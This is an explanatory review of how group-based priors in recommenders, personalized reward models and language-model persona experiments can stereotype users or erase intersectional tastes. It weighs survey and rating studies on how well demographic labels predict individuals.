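Knowing which tastes go together lets a system guess more from less evidence, and it also lets group differences in without any demographic field. Suppose that half of all users belong to a group R, which the system never records. In R, 80% of people ask for sources and 70% prefer X on some later question. Outside R, 20% ask for sources and 30% prefer X. Suppose also that the two choices are unrelated within each group. Of the people who ask for sources, 80% then belong to R, so the share who prefer X is

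$$
0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 62\%.
$$

Among people who don't ask for sources, the share who want X is 38%. A system that has learned this will give X to anyone who asks for sources. This is individual personalization, because the system is responding to the user's own choice, but asking for sources is connected to wanting X only through membership of R. Someone outside R who asks for sources will therefore get X, although 70% of people outside R want Y.

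Film and music recommenders rely on such connections. Many of them represent each user and each item as a vector, a list of numbers learned from everybody's ratings, and recommend the items whose vectors best match the user's. Guo, Krauth and colleagues proved in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) that such a system may be unable to recommend two items together to anybody, even if it can recommend each separately. For example, if four items lie at the north, east, south and west of a circle, and the system recommends the two nearest to the direction of a user's vector, it can never recommend north and south together. Items that few people like together end up far apart, so the system will recommend only one of them to a person who loves both, whatever her history.

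In one of their simulations, a fifth of users liked a minority topic and a mainstream topic equally. The system's only data about users was their ratings. More than 99% of its recommendations to these users came from the minority topic, when about 45% should have. It never recommended them a pair with one item from each topic, though 30% of pairs should have been mixed. This is close to intersectional erasure, because the system can represent either interest but not the combination. Guo and colleagues show that giving each user several vectors removes the geometric obstacle, but the system still has to learn the right vectors from the user's ratings.

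### When a minority's tastes drop out of the model

Under stronger assumptions, a recommender can miss a minority's tastes altogether. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) represents users' ratings as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In this model, majority and minority users each like only their own group's items. The system cannot learn the whole table, so it keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which is larger when more users share the pattern or rate more intensely.

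The theorem assumes that every pattern among the majority is stronger than any pattern among the minority, and that the system's cutoff falls between them. It also assumes that people rate honestly and that the system breaks ties in favour of popular items. Under these assumptions, every majority user gets her favourite item, and every minority user gets a popular item that doesn't interest her.

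Suppose nine people like only film A and four like only film B, and each rates the film they like 1 and the other 0. The singular values are $\sqrt{9} = 3$ and $\sqrt{4} = 2$. With a cutoff of 2.5, the system keeps only the first pattern and estimates everyone's rating of B as zero, including the four people who like it. Those four have both films tied at zero, and the tie-break gives them A. If B had seven fans, its singular value would be about 2.65 and all seven would get B.

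Fedorova and colleagues also trained a small language model to pick two of four books for readers on the website Goodreads. At least one pick was right for 98.8% of readers, compared with 83% for random picking. They then examined ten authors whose books the model rarely recommended correctly. When the wrong options came from popular authors, the model picked these ten authors' books for between 7% and 58% of the readers who wanted them, compared with 50% for random picking. After the researchers altered the training data so that 80% of the readers of popular books also added a book by one of the ten authors, the figure rose to at least 90% for every author. However, the test included only 10 to 26 readers who wanted each author's books. The language model also does not cut off weak patterns as the theorem describes, so the experiment supports the conclusion but does not test the mechanism.

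Personalized reward models have a similar structure. In the design by Barreto and colleagues, the score of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ for user $u$ is

$$
r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).
$$

The $d$ features $\phi_k$ come from pooled choices and are the same for everybody, while each user has their own weights $w_{u,k}$. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several other recent methods that rely on a small set of shared factors. If no feature captures a taste that only a few people have, the weights can't express it. In the shrinkage formula, $t$ is zero for that taste, so the user's own evidence gets no weight even after a thousand choices.

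The theorem applies to these models only by analogy, because a reward model's features describe the text of an answer, and developers fit them to choices instead of keeping the strongest patterns in a table. People who want the opposite of the majority are also much easier to serve than people who care about something the majority ignores. If most users like long answers, the model will have a feature for length, and someone who hates long answers needs only a negative weight on it. Some designs don't allow negative weights. Eldagla and colleagues compared two models with one shared feature each, using an artificial population whose members often wanted opposite things. The model that allowed negative weights predicted 89% of choices, while the other predicted 51%, which is about chance.

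Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found the pattern one would expect from the analogy. On a benchmark of simulated users, one personalized reward model predicted 89% of choices correctly for users with common preferences and 70% for users with rare ones. For another model, the figures were 89% and 34%. The paper attributes the gap to training data dominated by common preferences. Such data could produce the gap even if no feature were missing.

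### A sound guess and an exaggerated one

A first guess based on group averages, or prior, can be statistically sound. In *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, Ahn and Lin (2023) describe stereotyping as overgeneralizing from a group to its individual members, and discuss recommenders that amplify real differences in people's preferences. Both faults can be stated in terms of the prior.

In the overlap of P and Q, 80% want Y, so a system that predicts 95% puts the centre in the wrong place and exaggerates a real tendency. A developer can detect this by comparing the system's predictions with what people choose. A system can also have the right centre but assume that members of a group are more alike than they are. Suppose that the true variance between users is 1, as in the earlier example, but the system assumes 0.25. After four observations it would misjudge the user who is 2 units away by 1.6 instead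 of 1.0, and after sixteen by 1.0 instead of 0.4. Checking the group average would not reveal this fault. The recommenders that Guo and colleagues studied have an extreme form of it, since no amount of evidence can make them predict that someone likes both items.

Even an accurate estimate can lead to uniform treatment. If a system correctly believes that 80% of the overlap want Y, and always gives the likelier answer, it will give Y to all of them. This satisfies more people than giving X and Y in proportion, which would satisfy only 68%, but it makes the group look unanimous to anyone who sees only the answers. The two people who want X start 1.6 units away, even from the sound prior. With correct variances, sixteen observations would reduce that distance to about 0.45.

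## Surveys and ratings: how much a group label says about a person

A prior centred on a group is useful only if the group's members resemble each other more than they resemble everyone else. Surveys and ratings can measure this. Most of the evidence suggests that a demographic label predicts a group's average fairly well but individual members poorly. Some combinations of labels also matter where each label alone does not, although few studies have enough participants to test this.

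### Ratings of chatbot safety

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) looked for such combinations in an early study of chatbot ratings, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. They analysed 252 people's ratings of 1,340 conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, with between 60 and 104 people rating each conversation. Every rater answered at least 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and the researchers counted the reply as unsafe for that rater if any answer was "unsafe".

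In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait for the user to return. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Someone guessing the raters' answers without knowing their race would do best to guess "unsafe" for all 48, and would get 25 right. Guessing by race would get 32 right, which is a real improvement but still wrong for a third of the raters.

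To find out whether such differences hold across many conversations, Homan and colleagues used a multilevel model, a regression that allows for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same conversation. In simplified form,

$$
s_{ij} = \alpha + a_i + c_j + \beta_{\text{race}} + \beta_{\text{gender}} + \beta_{\text{race}\times\text{gender}} + \cdots
$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s tendency to find conversation $j$ unsafe, and two cut-offs divide it into "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". The term $a_i$ is how strict the rater is overall, and $c_j$ is how bad the conversation is. Without them, one strict person who rated hundreds of conversations would count as hundreds of strict people. The next two terms are the separate effects of the rater's race and gender, and the third is any additional effect of the two combined. The dots stand for age, education and the phase of data collection,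 each of which the model also combines with race.

Race alone made little difference. With other traits held fixed, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating was below 12.5% for White, East Asian, Black, South Asian, Indigenous and Latine raters. Gender probably made some difference, but there was only an estimated 38% probability that the difference was large. The combination of race and gender mattered more. White and South Asian women reported more safety problems than men of the same background, while East Asian women reported fewer than East Asian men. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Averaging over all women would partly cancel these opposite gaps and make gender look less important than it is.

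These estimates are uncertain because they rest on few people. The sample had only 24 raters, men and women combined, in the category the paper calls East Asian. Each rated many conversations, but extra ratings from one person mainly add information about that person. Ten raters were Indigenous. For Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education, the estimated odds of an "unsafe" rating were 3.12 times those of White raters, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 15.71. Their true odds could therefore be somewhat lower than those of White raters or many times higher. Homan and colleagues recommend large and varied pools of raters and, if money is short, having each person rate fewer conversations so that more people can take part.

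Country may also account for part of the South Asian result. The first two phases recruited people in India and the United States, and the third only in the United States. The model includes phase but not country, so its estimate for ethnicity may include some of the difference between raters in India and raters in the United States. The paper also contradicts itself about age, linking both older and younger raters to harsher judgments.

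Adding the combinations barely improved the model's predictions. Demographic traits and the phase of data collection explained 28.1% of the variation without the combinations and 29.7% with them. But a measure averaged over everybody will usually show little gain from recognizing a small group. Suppose that 20% of 990 people want answer Y, as do 80% of the ten people in a small intersection, and everyone else wants X. Giving everyone X satisfies 794 of the 1,000 people, and giving those ten people Y instead raises that to 800. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.6 percentage points, although the satisfied share of the intersection rises from 20% to 80%.

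Developers usually lose such differences before training starts, because they reduce several people's ratings to a single label. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, a 2024 workshop paper by Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, compared ways of doing this for safety data. It found that people's labels contradicted each other, and that existing methods of combining them erased differences between intersectional groups without resolving the contradictions. The outcome then depends on who is in the pool. If 40 White and 8 Black raters had judged the lynching reply at the rates above, about 20 of the 48 would have called it unsafe, and a majority vote would not have flagged it.

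### Training a model on one group's ratings

Differences in ratings matter more if they change what a model learns. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to gender-related prompts and rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The answers came from a model without safety filtering so raters would see a wide range of problems.

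Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on odds, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. Only seven of the 20 possible links between the four traits (gender, age, politics and ethnicity) and the five qualities were statistically significant, and no trait predicted all five. The focus on gender-related prompts may have made gender matter more than it would for ordinary requests.

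People in the same group often disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. For toxicity ratings, alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 for liberals, conservatives, White participants and Black participants. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns from people who often disagree with each other and whose average rating differs slightly from the men's.

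The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven base models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. On the same quality, models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

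These figures show that the choice of raters affects the model, but in all three comparisons, the group whose ratings produced the higher score had judged the original answers more harshly. The higher scores may simply reflect that harsh raters supply more examples of what to avoid. The scores also don't show whether liberals would prefer the model trained on liberals' ratings, which is the goal of group conditioning.

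How disagreement between raters was handled had a larger effect than which group was chosen. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking a majority vote, so a developer can lose useful information by aggregating ratings even within a carefully chosen group. Ali and colleagues compared groups by only one characteristic at a time. A Black liberal woman could contribute to three of the six groups, but no comparison isolated people like her, so the analysis could not have found a gender gap that reverses by ethnicity.

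### How poorly labels predict individuals

The European Social Survey asks random samples of people in many countries the same questions. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used 42 of these questions, on topics such as trust, immigration and health, to test whether language models can stand in for respondents in 30 countries. For comparison, Wang predicted people's real answers from five demographic facts, using an ordinary regression that compared each person only with others in the same country. The median multiple correlation, which measures how closely the best weighted combination of the five facts tracks the answers, was 0.210 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

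Squaring the figure gives the share of variation that the facts explain, 4.4%. Predictions based on them would typically have errors only about 2% smaller than predictions that gave everybody their country's average. Suppose that half of all people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and that membership in one of two equally large groups has a correlation of 0.21 with the answer. Then 60.5% of one group and 39.5% of the other say yes. Guessing from the group is right 60.5% of the time instead of 50%. A pollster would find this useful, but an assistant that relied on it would misjudge about four people in ten.

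The differences between country averages, by contrast, were not sampling noise. When Wang split the respondents into random halves, the two halves' country averages had a median correlation of 0.98. The language models also predicted averages better than individual answers. With as many as 20 facts about each respondent, their predictions had a median correlation of at most 0.028 with individual answers within a country in the main tests. On a set of 22 questions, naming the ends of the answer scale in words raised this correlation from 0.010 to 0.079, still far below that of the simple regression. Across countries, the better model's averages had a median correlation of 0.44 with the real ones. Predicting a country's averages well did not guarantee predicting its individuals well. The model matched Switzerland's pattern of average answers much better than Israel's, but it predicted individual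 Israelis better than individual Swiss. Both models were small and date from 2024, so the regression is better evidence of what information the labels contain.

The regression is linear, so it may miss effects that appear only when traits combine. If people's opinions were mostly unpredictable, a person's earlier answers might predict them no better than the labels do.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They trained a language model to predict people's ratings and varied what it received about the rater. It got nothing, or demographic facts, or examples of the person's earlier ratings, or a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that another model had inferred from those ratings. They then measured the value of each kind of information $g$ on people outside the training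 data:

$$
I(g) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, g).
$$

$H$ is the average surprisal of the real rating $Y$ of an item $X$, which is lower when the model gave that rating a higher probability. The value of the information $g$ is the amount by which it lowers $H$.

Earlier ratings helped on all four large datasets. The value profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the ratings the model had used to write them. Three of the datasets also had demographic facts, which added little on two of them, even when the model received all the facts together. One of the two was DICES, a set of chatbot safety ratings that Homan helped publish. It probably overlaps with the data of the 2023 study, so the gender gaps found in that study can exist without making an individual's next rating much easier to predict.

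The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, where political affiliation was highly predictive. But party differs from age or sex because people choose it largely based on their opinions. Whether "demographics" predict values depends partly on whether the researcher counts politics as a demographic trait. The model generally did best with both value profiles and demographics, so the labels contained some information that the profiles lacked.

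Sorensen and colleagues also grouped raters by their inferred values. On DICES and OpinionQA, eight such groups predicted ratings about as well as individual profiles for every rater. On the datasets of hate speech and moral judgments, grouping lost much more accuracy. On DICES and OpinionQA, people fell into a few types, and sorting by values identified these types better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Erasure is still a danger, because the method picks the few groups that minimize total error. A rare set of values may not get its own group, and the people who hold it are then placed in the closest available group, even if it fits them poorly.

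### What a label adds to a person's own answers

A group label may add nothing when a system already has information about many of a person's views. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) made this easier to test. They turned answers to 253 World Values Survey questions, from some 93,000 people in more than 70 countries, into plain statements of what each person believes. Researchers can give a model some of one person's statements and ask it about that person's other views.

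In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same survey for 480 people in 12 countries. Language models summarized each person's answers on 13 topics and the person's demographic traits. Another model then filled in the questionnaire in that person's place. With the demographic summary, 90.78% of its answers fell in the right range, compared with 90.54% without it. Wang, Ren and colleagues note that Jiang and colleagues had found the same.

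This result is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because the summaries already described the answers the model had to reproduce. In a harder test, the researchers removed everything about one topic and had the model infer the person's views on it from the other twelve topics. Accuracy was 57.4% with demographics and 54.8% without, so labels helped a little when direct evidence was missing, as one would expect of a prior. The test doesn't show whether people who differ from others with the same traits also benefited.

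The model also had difficulty with the reverse task, inferring demographic facts from people's values alone. The share it got right ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in Britain. Country was the easiest fact to infer, while in India the model was right about education only 7.5% of the time. Two people with similar values may have quite different backgrounds, so background is a weak guide to values.

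### Why labels help more with groups

Other evidence seems to favour group descriptions. *CommunityBench* tested how accurately a language model predicted survey answers from profiles built on different parts of a person's identity. For example, religion helped most on questions about citizenship, and social status helped on questions about the role of government. Profiles that combined all the identities were the most accurate, which *CommunityBench* presents as support for treating individuals as intersections of groups.

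The combined profile contained more information than any single identity, but its advantage could come from adding the separate effects together, as in a regression without combination terms, rather than from anything distinctive about the intersection. Separating the two explanations requires comparing models with and without the combinations, as Homan and colleagues did. *CommunityBench* also reports these results on a normalized scale, so readers can't tell how large the gain was. In its main tests, which used Reddit communities, models were less accurate for small communities than for popular ones, and an intersection of several identities will often be small.

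Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, better explain why studies disagree about demographics. They used three datasets in which many people had judged whether the same text was offensive. Several language models predicted these judgments with and without a demographic description of the rater. The description made almost no difference to how well the models predicted individuals' judgments. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two possible judgments, went from 0.587 to 0.589 for models given only instructions, and from 0.583 to 0.580 for models trained on the task.

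The researchers then averaged the same predictions over groups and over all raters of a text. For the models that received only instructions, the mean squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.230 for groups and from 0.191 to 0.132 for whole populations. The reason lies in how a judgment breaks down:

$$
y = c + \delta + \varepsilon .
$$

Here $c$ is how people in general judge the text, $\delta$ is how far people with the rater's traits tend to depart from that, and $\varepsilon$ is everything particular to the rater. Demographics can help predict $\delta$ but not $\varepsilon$. If the $\varepsilon$ terms are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, averaging over $n$ people reduces their contribution to the error from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/n$, but it doesn't remove a tendency that a group shares.

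On the yes-or-no question above, the first group says yes 60.5% of the time. A system without group labels predicts 50% for everyone, while a system with labels predicts the correct rate for each group.

| What the system predicts | Squared error without the label | Squared error with the label | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's answer | 0.250 | 0.239 | 4% |
| The average of 100 members | 0.0134 | 0.0024 | 82% |

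The same label with the same accuracy looks almost useless in the first row and very useful in the second. Averaging removes the individual variation that hides the label's effect, without adding information to the label. A study that scores individual predictions and a study that scores group averages can therefore reach opposite conclusions about demographics without either being wrong.

Ratings of offensiveness fit this account. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

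This does not explain the larger gain for whole populations. In the example, one group is 10.5 points above the overall average and the other is 10.5 points below, so the label would not help predict the average of both. The study also found that the models predicted too much agreement without demographic descriptions, which probably explains much of that gain. For 37.1% of texts, they predicted that fewer than one person in ten would take offence, when this was true of only 16.8%. With the descriptions, they predicted this for about 26% of texts. Some of this improvement might come simply because the descriptions indicate that raters differ, even if what the model has learned about particular groups is inaccurate.

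The models did have some accurate ideas about groups, but mostly when they were told to reason explicitly about how a rater's background might affect the reaction to a text. Even then, they were only slightly better than chance at predicting which texts a group would judge unusually harshly or mildly. Each group was also defined by a single trait, such as gender or region, so the group-level gain does not show that a model can predict the ratings of people who share a combination of traits.

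Developers therefore need group labels to check whether a safety rule fits women's judgments as well as men's, because that is a question about averages. When an AI assistant is deciding how to answer one woman, her own previous choices will usually be a better guide than the label.

### What predictive power cannot show

People don't always give the same answer twice, so part of the individual variation is noise, and the low correlations understate how closely labels track people's settled views. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the answers' reliability (the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions). If the reliability in the European survey were 0.7, the correlation of 0.210 would become 0.25, and if it were 0.5, the correlation would become 0.30. In either case, labels would still explain less than a tenth of the variation.

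A person's own ratings have a different weakness as evidence. Her earlier safety ratings may predict the next one because she uses the word "unsafe" freely. People in Raj's study similarly differed in how they used a rating scale. A system can learn her rating habits without learning what she values or which of two answers she would want.

All these datasets generally include too few people from small intersections to support reliable estimates. If a combination of traits describes 1% of people, a random sample of 1,095 will contain about 11 of them. Wang's study of the European survey drew 685 people per country for its simulations, which would include about seven. If around half of those seven said yes to a question, the margin of error would be about 37 percentage points either way. Analysts can merge such groups with larger ones or pull their estimates toward the average, but both methods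 may remove the difference they are looking for. A finding that intersections add little to prediction is therefore weaker evidence about small intersections, whose members are most at risk of erasure, than about common ones.

Predictive power also doesn't measure harm. In 1974, General Motors chose which workers to lay off by their hire dates, so adding race and sex to a model that already had those dates would not have improved its predictions. Yet the company laid off every Black woman in production. Similarly, demographics may add almost nothing to predictions once a system has a person's stated values, but its answers may still harm one group more than others. Testing for that harm requires records of what happened to the members of each group, which ratings and opinion surveys do not contain.

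## Experiments that describe the user to a model by group

A language model may misuse the information in demographic labels by exaggerating differences between groups or by ignoring what a user has plainly said. Researchers test for this by describing a person to a model and comparing its answers with those of the person or the person's group.

### What a demographic profile changes

The most direct test is *Alignment by Stereotyping*, which used 1,000 anonymous respondents to the World Values Survey. Seven language models answered 55 questions, five from each of 11 topics, under three conditions. They received no information about the respondent, a profile, or a conversation. The profile gave the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the conversation, the same details came up while a user asked a chatbot for career or investment advice.

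This study measures alignment as the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the respondent's own, averaged over respondents. A model can score fairly well without any information about the respondent, because most people give similar answers to some questions. The scores are therefore not comparable with the much lower correlations in Wang's European study, which compared different people's answers to the same question.

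The study's other main measure is the homogenization rate. The researchers first find the group centroid, here the median answer to each question in a demographic group. The rate is the share of respondents for whom the model's answers lie closer to that centroid than the respondent's own answers do:

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\lVert m_u - c_g\rVert < \lVert h_u - c_g\rVert\,\big].
$$

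Here $m_u$ is the model's set of answers for respondent $u$, $h_u$ is the respondent's own set, $c_g$ is the centroid and $N$ is the number of respondents. The bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If another randomly chosen member of the group answered in the model's place, the rate would be about 50%, since either person is equally likely to be nearer the centroid. The study uses this as its human baseline.

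| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Alignment, career / investment conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
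| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

A profile improved alignment in five of the seven models. The alignment score of GPT-5.1, the most recent of them, rose only from 0.584 to 0.613, and its homogenization rate was 80.8%. The two models that improved most, Llama-3.1-70B and QwQ-32B, had performed worst without a profile.

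The researchers also checked whether the models were moving toward each respondent's own group or just toward typical answers. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, recomputing the rate each time. For five models, including GPT-5.1, the real labels gave a higher rate than at least 95% of the shuffles on all six attributes, so these models do adjust their answers to the group in the profile. With 1,000 respondents, however, even a slight adjustment can pass this test, so passing it doesn't show whether the adjustment is the right size.

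*Alignment by Stereotyping* concludes that profiles improve alignment by replacing individuals with a prototype of their group, and that this is stereotyping rather than personalization.

### Whether a high homogenization rate is a fault

A profile contains only group information, so the best guess from it has to be close to the centre of the group. A model that has only a profile can therefore match the human baseline for homogenization only by becoming less accurate. Suppose members' answers to a question have a variance of 1. A model that always gives the group's mean has an average squared error of 1 and a homogenization rate of nearly 100%. A model that answers like a randomly chosen member matches the human baseline of 50%, but its average squared error is 2.

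Even a well-personalized system can have a high homogenization rate, because a careful estimate of one person is still pulled toward the prior. In the earlier shrinkage example, sixteen observations brought the estimate much closer to the user's true taste, but it was still nearer to the mean than her true taste was. She would therefore count toward the homogenization rate just as she would if the system had learned nothing about her.

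A low rate isn't necessarily good either. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate with a profile, 28.0%, but its alignment was worse than with no information. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked how much confidence a 57-year-old Serbian clerk had in elections. After a conversation about investments, it wrote that the answer was "None at all" and then chose the option for "A great deal". Erratic answers like this can be far from the centroid without being any closer to the person.

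The paper's bias amplification measure is a better test of exaggeration. It divides the distance between two groups' average answers in the model by the distance between the same groups in the survey, so an accurate model would score about 1. GPT-5.1 scored 0.951 with a profile, so it slightly understated the differences between groups even though its homogenization rate was 80.8%. Llama-3.1-70B was also close to 1, at 1.033. Four models clearly exaggerated the differences, with scores from 1.397 for Qwen2.5-7B to 1.770 for QwQ-32B. The evidence of stereotyping is therefore much stronger for those four than for GPT-5.1.

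Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case because its answers with a profile were both exaggerated and less accurate than its answers without one. The paper cites this model as evidence that homogenization doesn't come from a search for accuracy. That is fair for Qwen2.5-7B, but it doesn't apply to the five models that improved. Bias amplification also compares only the size of gaps and ignores their direction, so a model that swapped the views of young and old people could still score 1.

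The study doesn't compare the 0.613 score with how well the centroid itself aligns with the respondents. If the centroid scored much higher, GPT-5.1 would be a poor judge even of groups. If it scored about the same, GPT-5.1 would be getting nearly everything out of the profile that a group average can offer.

The rate also reveals little about intersectional erasure, because the researchers computed it separately for six attributes and averaged the results. In the P-and-Q example, X is the typical answer in each group, but eight of the ten people who belong to both want Y. A model that stereotyped the intersection by giving Y to all ten would have a homogenization rate of 0% for them on this question, because its answer is never closer to X than theirs. A model that personalized perfectly, giving each of the ten the right answer, would also score 0%.

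### What happened when a conversation replaced the profile

The homogenization rate was lower with a conversation than with a profile in all seven models, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. *Alignment by Stereotyping* takes this as a sign that conversation partly reverses stereotyping and recommends that systems accumulate a user's history instead of demographic labels.

But GPT-5.1's alignment also fell, to 0.539 after career conversations and 0.574 after investment ones, both below the 0.584 it scored with no information. DeepSeek-V3 and the two smallest models also did worse after a conversation than with no information. Qwen2.5-72B had the best alignment after a conversation but was still the most homogenizing model, at 71.7%. The models' answers moved away from the group's without getting closer to the person's. Small differences are uncertain because the instructions varied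 between conditions and the no-information score used the most common of 20 answers to each question, which removes some random variation.

This result is unsurprising given the design. Another model, GPT-5, played the user in these conversations from the survey respondent's demographic profile, so any personal details it added were invented and could not help predict the respondent's real answers. In one sample, the user asks whether a certificate in Excel, bookkeeping or project administration would raise his pay fastest. Even if a real respondent had asked this, it would reveal little about his views on religion or elections.

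The researchers also shortened the career conversations to see when the change occurred. GPT-5.1's rate was still above 80% after one or three turns but fell to 23.6% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate declined gradually, from 78.7% with a profile to 36.6% after five turns, while Qwen2.5-72B's never fell below 72%. The paper attributes the change to the individual detail that builds up in a longer conversation. GPT-5 made up that detail, however, so the detail may simply have skewed the models' answers.

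The study also measured centroid pull, the average difference between the model's distance from the centroid and the respondent's. The pull was stronger with a conversation than with a profile in five of the seven models, even though it affected a smaller share of respondents in all seven. This could happen if models pulled fewer people toward the centroid but pulled them further. The paper notes that the pull persists but doesn't discuss why it grew.

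To check the result on real users, the researchers took 80 conversations from PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings that Raj used. Four models' answers were further from the group centroids after a real conversation than with a profile. For GPT-5.1, the average distance rose from 1.775 to 1.979. The increase was clear in three models and uncertain in Llama-3.1-70B. The check measured only distance from the centroid and did not compare the models' answers with the users' own, so random answers could also have passed it.

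In a small test of memory, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the profile together with a few statements based on the respondent's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. Homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers suggest that the statements acted as "demographic fingerprints" that reinforced the profile. They call the test preliminary because it involved one model, kept the profile in place and used statements that correlate with group membership.

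There is a more favourable explanation. The statements were true of the respondent, so they may well have made GPT-5.1's answers more accurate. An answer that moves closer to the respondent's own without matching it still counts as homogenized. An alignment score would help to decide between the two explanations, but the paper does not report one for this test, so it is too early to conclude that remembering a user's values makes a system stereotype more.

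### People whose views are unusual for their group

Missing a user's unusual view is excusable when a model has only a profile, but it is a more serious failure when the prompt states that view and the model writes the group's typical one instead. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested for this failure with incongruous personas, which combine traits that rarely occur together in survey data, such as being a political liberal and supporting higher military spending. Each combination is uncommon, but the paper estimates that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

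Liu and colleagues took opinions from American surveys and paired each with a group, such as liberals, women or Black people. They asked seven models to write statements that someone in that group who held that opinion would agree with. Another model, GPT-4, judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt or its opposite, and its judgments closely matched those of human raters. The table shows how often the statements supported the opinion in the prompt, averaged over the seven models.

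| Topic | Opinion alone | Opinion with a group that holds it more often | Opinion with a group that holds it less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Incongruous personas scored 9.7 percentage points lower than congruous ones, averaged over the three topics. Compared with giving the model the opinion alone, adding a group label made almost no difference when the label fitted the opinion and lowered the score when it didn't. A user who has stated her view would have done better with these models if the system had left her group out of the prompt.

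The size of the gap is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2. It also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 showed no gap on gender and a small one on race, but its score on politics fell from 100% to 83.5%. The study's comparison of survey answers with writing is still relevant. The side of an issue that a model preferred in a multiple-choice survey was also the side it was easier to steer toward in writing only 51.5% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Results from multiple-choice questions, including those in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, may therefore not hold for the free text that users mostly get from a chatbot.

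*NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) tested personas with more traits on newer models. Each persona combined a stance on emigration from Nepal, a reason for it, a value orientation (toward family, nation or self) and an emotional tone. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 108 replies in these roles, and three native speakers labelled the replies without knowing the intended personas. The labels matched the intended trait in 59% to 77% of replies, depending on the trait, and all four traits matched in only 33%.

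The paper concludes that the models can adopt one trait fairly well but struggle to hold four at once. Its figures don't establish this. Every prompt contained all four traits, so the models were never tested with only one. If errors on the four traits were unrelated, all four would match about 24% of the time, below the observed 33%. The 33% seems to reflect ordinary errors accumulating across traits, with no sign that combining them caused extra errors. Some mismatches may also come from the judging, because the same speakers often disagreed about which persona real comments expressed.

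Nyachhyon and colleagues also found no difference between personas that fit supposed Western defaults and personas built on Nepali family or national values. This doesn't show that newer models have closed the gap in the 2024 study, because "congruent" here means close to a Western outlook rather than common in survey data, and with so few replies the test could only have detected a gap of about 20 points or more.

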